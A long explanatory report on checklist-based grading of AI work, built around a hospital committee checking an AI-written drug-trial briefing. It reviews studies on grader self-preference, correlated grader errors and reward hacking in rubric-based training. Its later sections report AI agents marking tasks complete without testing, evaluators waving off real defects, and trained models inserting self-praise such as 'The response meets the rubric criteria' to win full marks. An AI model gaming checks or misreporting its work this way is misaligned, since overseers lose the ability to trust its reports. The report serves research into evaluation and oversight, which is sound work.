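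There is also evidence that a grader's verdict sometimes depends little on the checklist item. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 medical conversations in which a small language model rewrote each criterion to mean the reverse. According to the paper, the grader's verdict should have changed every time, but it changed in only 16.8% of cases when one model had written the medical answer and 32.2% when another had. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been legitimate, because an answer that never mentions hospital fails both "advises the patient to go to hospital" and "advises the patient not to go to hospital". The small model may also have made mistakes in reversing the criteria. But if even half of the unchanged verdicts were wrong, the verdict often depended on the answer's general quality and not on the item.

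Negative wording can also lead a grader to record the wrong verdict after assessing the work correctly. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a criterion that an answer meets only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. They tested it on an answer consisting entirely of requests for information. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained correctly that the answer failed, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the answer but gave no explanation. This is only one example, but it supports the rule that a pass should never mean something bad is present.

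The committee can test for both faults cheaply by reversing an item and checking that the verdict changes.

### Two labels or three

Sharma and colleagues' graders could mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The graders' F1 scores against the human verdicts were 0.53 to 0.57 with these three labels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. The team concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish better reports from worse ones.

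However, the team created the two-label verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Merging labels removes disagreements even if nobody judges more accurately. Suppose a person and an AI grader judge 100 items and agree on 70 (40 satisfied, 10 partially satisfied and 20 not satisfied). In 16 of the 30 disagreements, one says "partially" and the other says "not". In the other 14, one says "satisfied" and the other says "partially". Merging removes the first 16 disagreements, so agreement rises from 70% to 86%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rises, from 0.53 to 0.72, if the disagreements are split evenly in both directions.

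Random guessing also gets a higher F1 score with two labels than with three, about 0.50 compared with 0.33 when the labels are equally common. Some of the 20-point gain therefore comes from scoring two labels instead of three.

How much the committee loses by merging labels depends on what it is deciding. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the three research agents finished in the same order with or without merging, so ranking them with two labels lost little. But with two labels, a briefing that names nine of ten serious side effects would get the same verdict as one that names none. Although the committee would reject both, the producer needs to know how much work remains.

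Merging labels can also make a checklist more lenient. Some of Sharma and colleagues' criteria describe faults and subtract points when a report satisfies them. A report that partially satisfied such a criterion received half the penalty under the three-label scheme and none under the two-label one. If the committee merges labels, it should decide for each item whether "partially" counts as met or unmet. Asking for a yes-or-no verdict from the start might give different results again, because the verifier would have to think about where the boundary lies.

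### Repairing items with human verdicts

Disagreement between human and AI graders can show which checklist items need rewriting. Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, tried this on GRoLTS, a checklist of 21 yes-or-no items for reporting statistical studies that follow people over time and sort them into groups, or classes, by how they change. Five AI models applied the checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress that people had already graded.

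The worst item was whether a paper included plots of the average trajectories "for each model". The AI graders usually said yes if they found at least one plot, but the human raters required plots for every model the researchers had fitted. They agreed only about 10% of the time. The same confusion between "all" and "some" affects the item "The figures in Table 1 match the trial reports".

The team dropped that item and three others. They split two of the remaining items into separate questions, such as whether a paper gave the size of each class for the final model and whether it did so for all the models tested. They also made several items more specific, then discussed the changes with eight experts. Fleiss' kappa among the five AI graders and the human rater was 0.60 on the revised list of 19 items, up from 0.41.

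Part of the rise comes from dropping the worst items, not from clearer wording, because removing them raises average agreement even if the others stay the same. Suppose people and AI graders agree 80% of the time on 17 items and 30% of the time on the other four. Overall agreement is about 70%, and deleting the four raises it to 80% without any change to the remaining items. The published kappas cover each version of the list as a whole, so they don't show how much the retained items improved.

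The human verdicts also complicate the comparison. For the stress studies, the team carried over verdicts on the old items to the new ones. A "no" on the old item about class sizes could mean that the paper reported them for some models or for none, so it doesn't settle the new item about the final model. Carrying over the verdicts could have raised or lowered agreement, and van der Kuil and colleagues suspect that it distorted the results for three items. New annotations of two other groups of studies gave similar kappas of 0.60 and 0.61, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the old verdicts. But the AI graders didn't apply the original checklist to those studies, so those kappas can't show that the new checklist improved agreement.

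Higher agreement on items also only slightly improved the ranking of the stress studies. The average correlation between the AI and human rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.55. GPT-5 mini's correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.41, although its kappa with the human rater rose from 0.52 to 0.73.

The revised checklist also covers less. Two of the deleted items were about whether a paper reported why data were missing and which variables were related to people dropping out. Both can affect whether a study's conclusions are sound. If the committee deleted whatever its verifiers found hardest, it might first delete the item on eligible patient groups, even though that item comes closest to checking whether the recommendation is safe for the hospital's patients.

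### Repairing items without them

Collecting human verdicts is expensive, so it would help if disagreement among AI graders were enough to show which criteria need repair. Han and Kim tested this with five graders from three companies on news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue. For each quality being judged, Han and Kim identified the criteria on which the graders disagreed most in a trial set. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those criteria without seeing any human verdicts. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of criteria chosen at random from the rest of the list.

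Rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the graders on the news summaries from 0.577 to 0.646, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Rewriting the control criteria instead left it at 0.572, so the choice of criteria mattered. But the graders' correlation with the human experts' ratings barely changed (−0.007, with a 95% range from −0.037 to 0.021).

On the other two datasets, agreement did not increase enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set beforehand. On all three datasets, the graders' verdicts were slightly closer to people's after the control rewrites than after the rewrites of disputed criteria, though these differences could easily be due to chance.

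This is probably because disagreement shows that an item has more than one reading, but not which one its writer intended. In the committee's item on "serious side effects", some graders might take "serious" in its formal sense and others might take it to mean "severe". Rewriting the item to require "every side effect described as severe" would make the graders agree, but it would also let a briefing omit a death that the trial report didn't describe with that word.

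Han and Kim's experiment has limits. Only 5 of the 34 criteria for the medical conversations changed, and these applied to just 15% of the cases. Three of the five graders came from the same company as the model that rewrote the criteria. A small improvement in agreement with people remains possible. Still, for the news summaries, agreement clearly rose with no sign of better verdicts.

The two experiments are compatible. Van der Kuil and colleagues could see the human raters' decisions and rewrite items to match. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear items, then consulting the original instructions or a small number of human verdicts to settle the meaning. The committee can ask whoever wrote the item.

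Han and Kim also had the model rewrite the full criteria once without adding requirements, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. Added requirements are therefore a more likely cause than rewording for the large losses in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

### Keeping only the items that graders agree on

Another approach is to discard checklist items on which graders often disagree. For each item, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, count the answers on which all the graders give the same verdict. They add 1 to this count and divide by the number of answers plus 2, so that an item tested on only a few answers can't get a perfect score. An item with unanimous verdicts on 17 of 18 answers would score 18/20, or 0.90. The strictest version of the filter keeps only items that score at least 0.80.

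This rule is less strict than an earlier one that kept an item only if the graders agreed on every answer. Suppose three graders are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. They will all agree on a given answer about 86% of the time, but on all 15 answers only about 10% of the time. The earlier rule would therefore discard about nine in ten good items, and more as the number of answers grew.

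On the legal memos from Yang and colleagues' experiment, Chen and colleagues' filter raised the graders' agreement with human verdicts (kappa) from 0.604 to 0.743. This is encouraging because the filter uses no human verdicts, but the higher figure covers only the items the filter kept. In two groups of financial research tasks, it kept 286 of 624 items and 81 of 195, discarding more than half of each list.

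The filter also misses errors that graders share. If every grader wrongly passes the same memo, the filter counts their agreement as a sign that the item is clear. On the legal memos, an item's score barely predicted whether the graders agreed with people about it (a correlation of 0.127). The AI graders passed 55.6% to 62.9% of cases, compared with 47.1% for the human verdicts. The filter needs at least three graders to provide useful information about an item.

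Another reason to keep an item, besides agreement, is that it separates stronger AI systems from weaker ones. Chen and colleagues and *From Structure to Validity* (2026) both select items on this basis. On one group of financial tasks, 49 well-chosen items ranked the systems about as accurately as 131 chosen at random. Using fewer items saves money when ranking systems, but an acceptance checklist still needs its item on the dose even if the last 50 briefings all gave the correct dose.

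### Criteria that change during grading

All these experiments depend on somebody knowing what to ask for before grading starts. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine software professionals who found that they didn't know this in advance. They had to write automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. An assistant called EvalGen could suggest criteria, and the participants graded some of the model's outputs to show what they wanted.

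Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. Some changes added a criterion for a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and others altered the meaning of an existing criterion. Two participants at first failed any output containing an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Another participant hadn't decided whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said that "it's hard to know until you see it".

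The study calls this *criteria drift* and describes a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but must grade outputs to discover their criteria. Sadler similarly argued that graders find out which criteria matter only by reading the work. The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with an unfamiliar tool. A committee of doctors would probably know its requirements better. But the task was much simpler than assessing a medical briefing, and participants still failed to anticipate what they would see.

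If the statistician spots double-counted patients and the committee adds an item about them, the checklist now catches something that was always an error. But if the committee finds that most briefings have a few wrong figures and changes "every figure" to "most figures", it has lowered its standard to fit what the producer can do. That might be reasonable if the original standard was needlessly strict, but the committee should decide based on the harm to patients, not on how many briefings fail.

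Later projects make revising the checklist part of the process. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a system that compares pairs of answers and adds criteria when new weaknesses appear. Some of the added criteria concerned evidence and practicality, and others penalised answers that listed too much. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) starts from experts' margin comments on documents. A language model uses the current checklist to predict the comments. The system then compares the predictions with the actual comments, revises criteria that were too broad, and adds missing ones. Experts often find it easier to object to a particular sentence than to write a general rule, so this method could help a committee that doesn't know where to start.

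Human involvement can also keep a list short. *Who Validates the Validators?* compares a fully automatic tool with EvalGen, for which the researchers chose the criteria themselves. For a system that wrote product descriptions, EvalGen produced four checks that caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the automatic tool produced nine that caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs, which would be far too many for most purposes. On a medical task, both tools caught 33% of the bad outputs, EvalGen with three checks and the automatic tool with five.

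These findings mean that the committee should try out its checklist before finalizing it, not that it should leave the list open while it decides which briefings to accept. One participant in the EvalGen study thought that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The committee could do the same with old briefings that it no longer has to accept or reject. Its reviewers could grade them, add missing items to the checklist and settle disagreements about wording, then finalize the list and apply it to new briefings. Keeping the two sets separate matters because a list revised to suit one set of briefings will look more reliable on that set than on the next.

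## Experiments on self-grading and independence

After settling on the checklist, the hospital committee has to decide who will apply it. The agent that wrote the briefing has already read the twelve trial reports and could mark most of the items in minutes, but it is also likely to repeat its own mistakes. If it read 214 patients as 412 when it filled in Table 1, it may do so again when it checks the table.

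Self-grading also has milder forms. The committee might give the checklist to another model from the same developer, which probably learned from much of the same data. Or it might use an unrelated verifier but let the agent write the checklist items, so that the agent determines what the verifier checks.

### How to measure self-preference

A grader that passes 95% of its own output isn't necessarily biased, because the output may be good or the grader may be lenient with everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, allow for both possibilities. They look only at items that the work really fails, and divide one error rate by another:

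self-preference ratio = (share of its own failed items that a grader wrongly passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failed items that it wrongly passes)

If a grader wrongly passes 30% of its own failed items and 20% of those from unrelated models, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Models from the grader's own family don't count as unrelated.

Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, produced work and then graded their own and each other's. The work came from three datasets. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. The team also took 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests from LiveCodeBench and treated each test as an item. Software could determine the right verdict on these two datasets, so a lenient verdict could be identified as an error rather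 than a difference in taste. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 items written by people, some covering matters such as tone. It has no known right verdicts, so the team used the majority vote of five models from different families.

Eight of the twelve graders clearly favoured their own programs on LiveCodeBench. The table shows five of the twelve.

| Grader | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failed tests wrongly passed | Ratio |
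|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so high mainly because it missed only 1.9% of the failures in unrelated models' programs. Its own programs failed only 337 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of those, or about 2% of all the tests it graded on its own work. Llama 4 Maverick had a much lower ratio but missed more than three-quarters of its own failures, so a committee that chose its grader by the ratio alone could choose badly. Still, GPT-5 missed 38% of its own failures, which is a substantial share.

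Part of the gap may arise because strong models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for anyone to find. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, so the effect shrank but did not disappear. The comparison doesn't rule out this explanation completely, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and one obscure.

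The graders may have been repeating their own misunderstandings rather than favouring themselves. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the program will probably misunderstand it again when it grades the program. There is also some evidence that recognition matters. The team asked nine of the graders whether they had written each output. On code, their combined ratio was 1.88 for their own work that they recognised and 0.72 for their own work that they didn't. But a model may find it easiest to recognise its most typical work, which may also contain its most typical misunderstandings. Under either explanation, the committee needs a different verifier.

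The results on IFEval were weaker. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, based on 7 wrong passes among 32 failures, with a margin of error from 0.48 to 2.53.

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues converted the verdicts into scores out of 100 and adjusted for each grader's general leniency. The smallest Gemma model gave itself 10.9 points too many and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 too many, a gap that could change the order of the leading models. The other ten graders were within 3 points of the reference on their own work, and five of them scored themselves too low. However, the reference was only the majority vote of AI graders, which may share a family's biases. When the team left each grader's family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

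On IFEval, graders showed much less self-preference when they marked checklist items than when they chose between two answers, perhaps because comparing answers directly makes it easier for a model to spot its own. A single overall score limited self-preference about as well as separate items did. Marking items one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than marking them all together, but Huynh and colleagues often found that grades from separate requests agreed better with people's. On HealthBench, items about communication and emergency referrals were especially prone to self-preference. It was also slightly stronger on items that describe a fault, which is another reason to word items so that a pass means something good.

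### Related models and a null result

A model from the same developer is a poor substitute for an unrelated evaluator. When a program had failed a test, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B was about nine times as likely to wrongly pass it if the program came from GPT-5, another OpenAI model, as if it came from an unrelated model. The ratio for its own programs was lower, at 6.0.

In contrast, Lin's exam experiment found no sign that either of the two model families favoured its own answers. The table shows the average marks.

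| Graders | Answers by GPT-5.6 Luna | Answers by Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 86.4% |

By these figures, the Sonnet graders put their own family 0.3 points ahead, although Lin describes each family as slightly kinder to the other. Comparing the two rows is more informative. If both families favoured themselves, the Luna graders would place Luna higher relative to Sonnet than the Sonnet graders did. They placed it slightly lower, 1.2 points behind instead of 0.3.

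The two experiments measured different things. Lin compared average marks, which can hide a strong preference that affects only failed items. If GPT-5 had been as strict with its own programs as with unrelated ones, it would have wrongly passed about 6 of its failed tests instead of 128. The extra 122 raise its average score by only about 2 percentage points, even though its ratio is 20. A difference that small could easily go unnoticed in an experiment with 24 questions, where most answers earned high marks.

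Lin's graders also had an official answer for 16 of the 24 questions, while Pombal and colleagues' graders had to work out what each program would do. A grader with an official answer is less likely to repeat its own misunderstanding. Comparing the families' marks with and without the official answer would test this explanation. Lin also points out that the experiment can't separate self-preference from other differences between the two models, because it used only one model per family. The null result is therefore encouraging for items with a clear source of truth, such as the figures in Table 1, but it gives the committee little reason to let the agent judge its own recommendation.

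### Why several graders can share one blind spot

The committee could instead appoint a panel of AI graders and follow the majority. Suppose each of three graders misses 20% of defects. If their errors are independent, exactly two of them miss a given defect 9.6% of the time and all three miss it 0.8% of the time, so the majority misses about 10%. If they always miss the same defects, the majority misses 20%, the same as a single grader.

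Real panels are somewhere in between. Suppose half of each grader's misses are defects that no grader on the panel can see, and the other half are independent. A panel of three then misses 13% of defects and a panel of nine misses 10%, compared with 2% for nine fully independent graders. Adding more graders of this kind cannot bring the panel's miss rate below 10%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated the average correlation between two models' errors, *r*, and used a standard formula from survey statistics:

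effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*k* is the number of graders and *r* is their average correlation. Nine graders are worth nine votes if *r* is 0 and one vote if *r* is 1. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, their answer was right 90.9% of the time. The committee should therefore not treat a unanimous answer as near-certain.

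On the first set of sentences, the majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But Kohli could identify the best model only because the right answers were available. A committee that had to choose a grader without those answers would do better with the panel, since the nine models averaged about 67.5% on the first set. The task also wasn't checklist grading, and some of the sentences were ambiguous enough that human readers disagreed about them, so a model's "error" may have been a defensible reading.

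*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found similar evidence for checklists. It compared two kinds of AI grader on about 5,000 verdicts for which human judgements existed. One kind, which includes a model called Jev, gives a probability for each permitted answer, with no explanation. The other kind is ordinary language models, which can reason before they answer. Despite this difference, the language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second model of Jev's kind, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models also repeated the errors.

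These "errors" are disagreements with human verdicts. Most of the tasks asked for a level on a scale, and AI graders may share a stricter idea than humans of what each level means. If a human label is wrong, every competent grader will also appear to make the same mistake. The result shows that one AI grader is a weak check on another, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous doses both would miss.

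Choosing better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Kohli reports that the study covered more than 350 models and that, on some tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

A panel can still reduce self-preference, because the producer has only one vote. When Pombal and colleagues had five models from different families grade GPT-5's programs by majority, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2, even though GPT-5 was one of the five. Some of the remaining self-preference comes from shared errors. On tests that every model's program had failed, the five graders tended to wrongly pass the same ones.

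The committee could also reject an item if any one of three graders fails it. If each grader misses 20% of defects and wrongly fails 5% of sound items, and their errors are independent, this rule would miss 0.8% of defects and wrongly fail about 14% of sound items. But it would still miss 20% of defects if the graders all missed the same ones, so no voting rule can replace a verifier that misses different defects. For Table 1, a program that compares the figures with a data file from the trial registry is likely to fail in different ways from a language model, as is the statistician with the printed reports.

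### Agents that mark their own tasks complete

Software developers have practical experience with self-grading because their agents often work for hours unsupervised. VentureBeat describes an agent that finished moving a codebase to a new system. The automatic checks looked fine, but several pieces had never been compiled, and nobody noticed for days.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reports a similar problem in long projects that pass from one agent session to the next. A later session would see that earlier ones had made progress and declare the job done. To prevent this, Anthropic had an agent expand the user's request into a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, before any coding began. One entry for a chat application read "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", followed by five steps for checking it.

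Starting every item at "fail" is a sensible default that the committee could use on its form, because an unchecked item then can't count as a pass. But it doesn't help if the producer changes the entries without doing the checks. According to a summary of the same post, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents often marked features complete without testing them end to end. For example, they relied on tests of individual pieces of code and missed failures in the interface.

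In a later engineering post, Anthropic describes giving the checks to a separate agent. When agents evaluated their own work, they confidently praised it even when a person could see that it was mediocre. In the new system, one agent planned an application, another built it, and a third evaluated it by clicking through it as a user would. Each criterion had a threshold, and work that fell below any of them was sent back. One stage of a game-making program had 27 criteria for its level editor alone.

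Separating the evaluator from the builder was not enough to make it strict. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer had to read its logs, find verdicts he disagreed with and revise its instructions over several rounds. The evaluator still missed some bugs after that, but he found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

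The three-agent system built a playable game, while the single agent's game was not playable. Each setup was run only once, and the three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much and included a planner, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the evaluator contributed. With a newer model, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the builder already handled reliably, but it remained useful for harder parts.

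The closest parallel to the trial briefing is a demonstration in *Outcomes*, a guide to an Anthropic product (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026). One agent wrote a one-page brief on the economics of charging electric cars and quoted every source. A separate grader then opened each source, searched for the quotation, decided whether it supported the claim, and marked seven items on coverage. The grader used the same model as the writer but couldn't see the writer's reasoning.

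The first draft met five of the seven checklist items. It gave no figure for the fees that charging stations pay for peak power use, and it cited a news article for a charging company's losses, but the checklist required the company's annual or quarterly report. The writer added the figure and replaced the article with a document from the regulator's website. The grader rejected the second draft too, because the document was a press release the company had filed there. On the third attempt the writer cited the annual report, and the brief passed after 13 minutes.

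Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader will usually approve everything if the items are loose. A grader can pass "check that the brief covers demand charges" if the brief has one paragraph on the subject, but it can't pass an item that requires a dollar figure unless the brief contains one. The advice is hard to follow consistently. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for the same product, also calls for explicit criteria, yet its sample checklist requires growth assumptions to be "explicitly stated and reasonable". That item combines two criteria, and whether the assumptions are reasonable depends on the grader's opinion.

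The demonstration was a single run and doesn't show whether the grader missed anything. A fresh start also gives the grader only partial independence. It keeps the grader from being persuaded by the writer's reasoning, but Pombal and colleagues' graders didn't have the writer's reasoning either, and many still favoured their own work.

### When the producer writes the tests

An impartial verifier can still apply a test that contains the producer's mistake. Suppose the agent writes a program to average the results of the twelve trials, and wrongly treats a fall in the number of headache days as a bad outcome. If the agent also writes the test, it will make the same mistake in the expected answer, and the program will pass no matter who runs the test. The expected answer has to come from somewhere else, such as the statistician's hand calculation for two of the trials.

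In Anthropic's three-agent system, the builder proposed what it would make and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal before coding began. This prevents the builder from changing the standard to suit finished work. Both agents could still misread the user's request in the same way, particularly if they are the same model.

A training guide from Anthropic recommends a stronger procedure for fixing known faults. The agent first writes a test that reproduces the fault. The developer confirms that the existing program fails the test for the expected reason, then saves the test. The agent repairs the program only after this, and the system prevents it from editing the test. The agent still writes the test, but the test's failure on the faulty program shows that it can detect a fault, much as catching a planted defect does for a verifier.

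The guide overstates the result when it calls a pass on this test proof that the fault is gone. The program might handle the tested case correctly and fail on a similar one. This risk is greater when developers train a model to pass the tests.

### Dividing the work

The committee can use these findings to assign four roles. The table gives one arrangement for the trial briefing.

| Role | Who takes it | What they work from | What they may not do |
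|---|---|---|---|
| Write the items | The clinician, with the statistician testing them on old briefings | The treatment decision and the sources of truth | Adjust the items to suit the new briefing |
| Produce the briefing | The AI agent | The task and the twelve trial reports | Edit the items or record verdicts |
| Verify | A program, an AI grader from another developer and the statistician | The briefing, the items and the sources | See the agent's reasoning or each other's verdicts |
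| Settle disputes | A hospital pharmacist with no other role | The disputed item, the verdicts and the cited pages | Rewrite the item to justify a verdict |

The agent may suggest items, since it might think of a side effect the clinician forgot. She should compare its suggestions with the trial reports and decide which to keep. If the hospital can't spare three people, the clinician could also verify some items, because keeping the agent from grading itself matters more than separating every human role. She knows what she meant by the items, but for that reason she may not notice ambiguous wording.

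In engineering, independent verification usually requires more than a new reviewer. The verifying team may have its own methods, managers and budget, so that the builder can't decide what it tests or press it to meet a deadline. A grader that comes with the agent lacks most of this independence if the company that supplies the agent also chooses the grader's model and writes its instructions. The problem is more serious when AI companies assess the risks of their own systems. The hospital can gain some independence cheaply by choosing the grader and controlling the checklist items itself.

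The arrangement also borrows from blind double marking, in which two examiners grade an exam paper without seeing each other's marks and a third person may settle a large difference. Hiding the marks stops one examiner from influencing the other, but it doesn't remove a misconception that both learned from the same textbook. Nor does it remove errors that AI graders share because of similar training. Hiding the producer's name may not be enough to make the grading blind if a grader can recognise its own style.

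Disputes also show only the defects that at least one verifier catches, so the pharmacist should recheck a random sample of the items that everyone passed. The committee should occasionally slip in a briefing with a few planted defects to find out which ones all its verifiers miss.

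## Experiments in which the producer is trained to pass the list

Developers also use checklists to train the producer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 checklist items for each medical or scientific question, and labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

During training, the model writes several answers to the same question. An AI grader marks every item on each answer, and a program combines the verdicts into a score called the *reward*. If every item describes something desirable, the usual formula is:

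reward = total weight of the items passed / total weight of all items

The program then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. It repeats this over thousands of questions. The model usually doesn't see the list, but it picks up whatever habits raise the score.

Suppose a developer trains an agent to write trial briefings using three items: the dose matches the trial report (weight 5), the briefing names every serious side effect (3), and it advises readers to consult a specialist (2). A briefing that passes all three earns 1.0. One that passes only the dose item earns 0.5, and so does one that gives a dangerous dose but passes the other two. An agent that can't reliably get the dose right can still gain 0.2 every time by adding a sentence about specialists.

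*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving the work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes. The verifier may pass items that the answer doesn't meet, or it may judge every item correctly while the list omits whatever got worse.

### When the verifier is wrong

The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, one run used a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies applied the same lists to answers from the test set, but their verdicts were not used in training.

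Every 25 training steps, the team took the items that the training grader had just started to pass and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

The rise is better evidence than the level, because a grader whose verdicts vary at random will start to pass some items even if the answers stay the same, and many of those passes will be wrong. The panel may also have been wrong in some of the disagreements, since GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members in a separate comparison with human experts.

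Results on HealthBench, whose lists were not used in training, support the main finding. With the weaker grader, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, although its training reward was still rising. With the stronger grader, the score reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

The team used AI models to sort 53,447 wrongly passed items by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound requirement. In 35%, the grader inferred something that the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted something that was vaguer than the requirement or different from it. The cheap grader made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the mix of causes was much the same. Splitting compound items would remove some of these errors, whichever grader the committee uses.

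A pass may depend little on what the answer contains. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers from training and had a model delete whatever satisfied a particular item, leaving the generic remarks. GPT-4o-mini still marked the item as passed 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. In another example, an item required the answer to ask where a patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but it passed.

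Models can also learn to praise their own answers. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first taught a model to imitate answers written with the list in view, then trained it on the checklist reward. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its science answers for remarks about their own correctness, length or compliance. One answer included the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria" and received full marks. When the same grader re-marked the flagged answers after being told to ignore such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A model prepared instead with a teacher's word-by-word guidance on its own drafts had only 1.7% of its answers flagged.

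In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in the reward to establish cause and effect, adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. It started between steps 68 and 478, so a developer who checked for hacking only in the first few hundred steps could have missed it. Ordinary training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

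### When the list is incomplete

A better grader can't penalise a fault that no item describes. Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 questions to compare the original model with the medical model trained under the stronger grader. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the checklists, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the checklists, on a scale of 1 to 7.

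| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that 90.2% of the lists' weight was on items requiring something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 8.6% was on items requiring the answer to be free of errors or unwanted material. Training raised the pass rate on the first group from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The pass rate for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

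Longer answers also contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of "presence" items an answer passed. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims.

The judges' instructions probably widened the reversal. The judges had no checklist, but they had to rate conciseness and count false claims before giving an overall score. They were also told to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The lawyers who compared memos had no such instructions and usually chose the longer memo. No human experts gave overall judgements of the medical answers, and the team trained only one model per setup, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

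It was smaller on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the lists and errors and unwanted material carried 22.5% of the weight. Among conversations with a clear winner under both methods, the judges preferred the trained model 68% of the time when they used the lists, and preferred the original model 57% of the time when they didn't. But the model had trained on the other lists, so this doesn't show that training on better-balanced lists would avoid the problem.

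### Remedies for a bad verifier

The simplest remedy is a stronger grader, which in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even with the stronger grader, the trained science model beat the original model in only 37.6% of comparisons made without a list.

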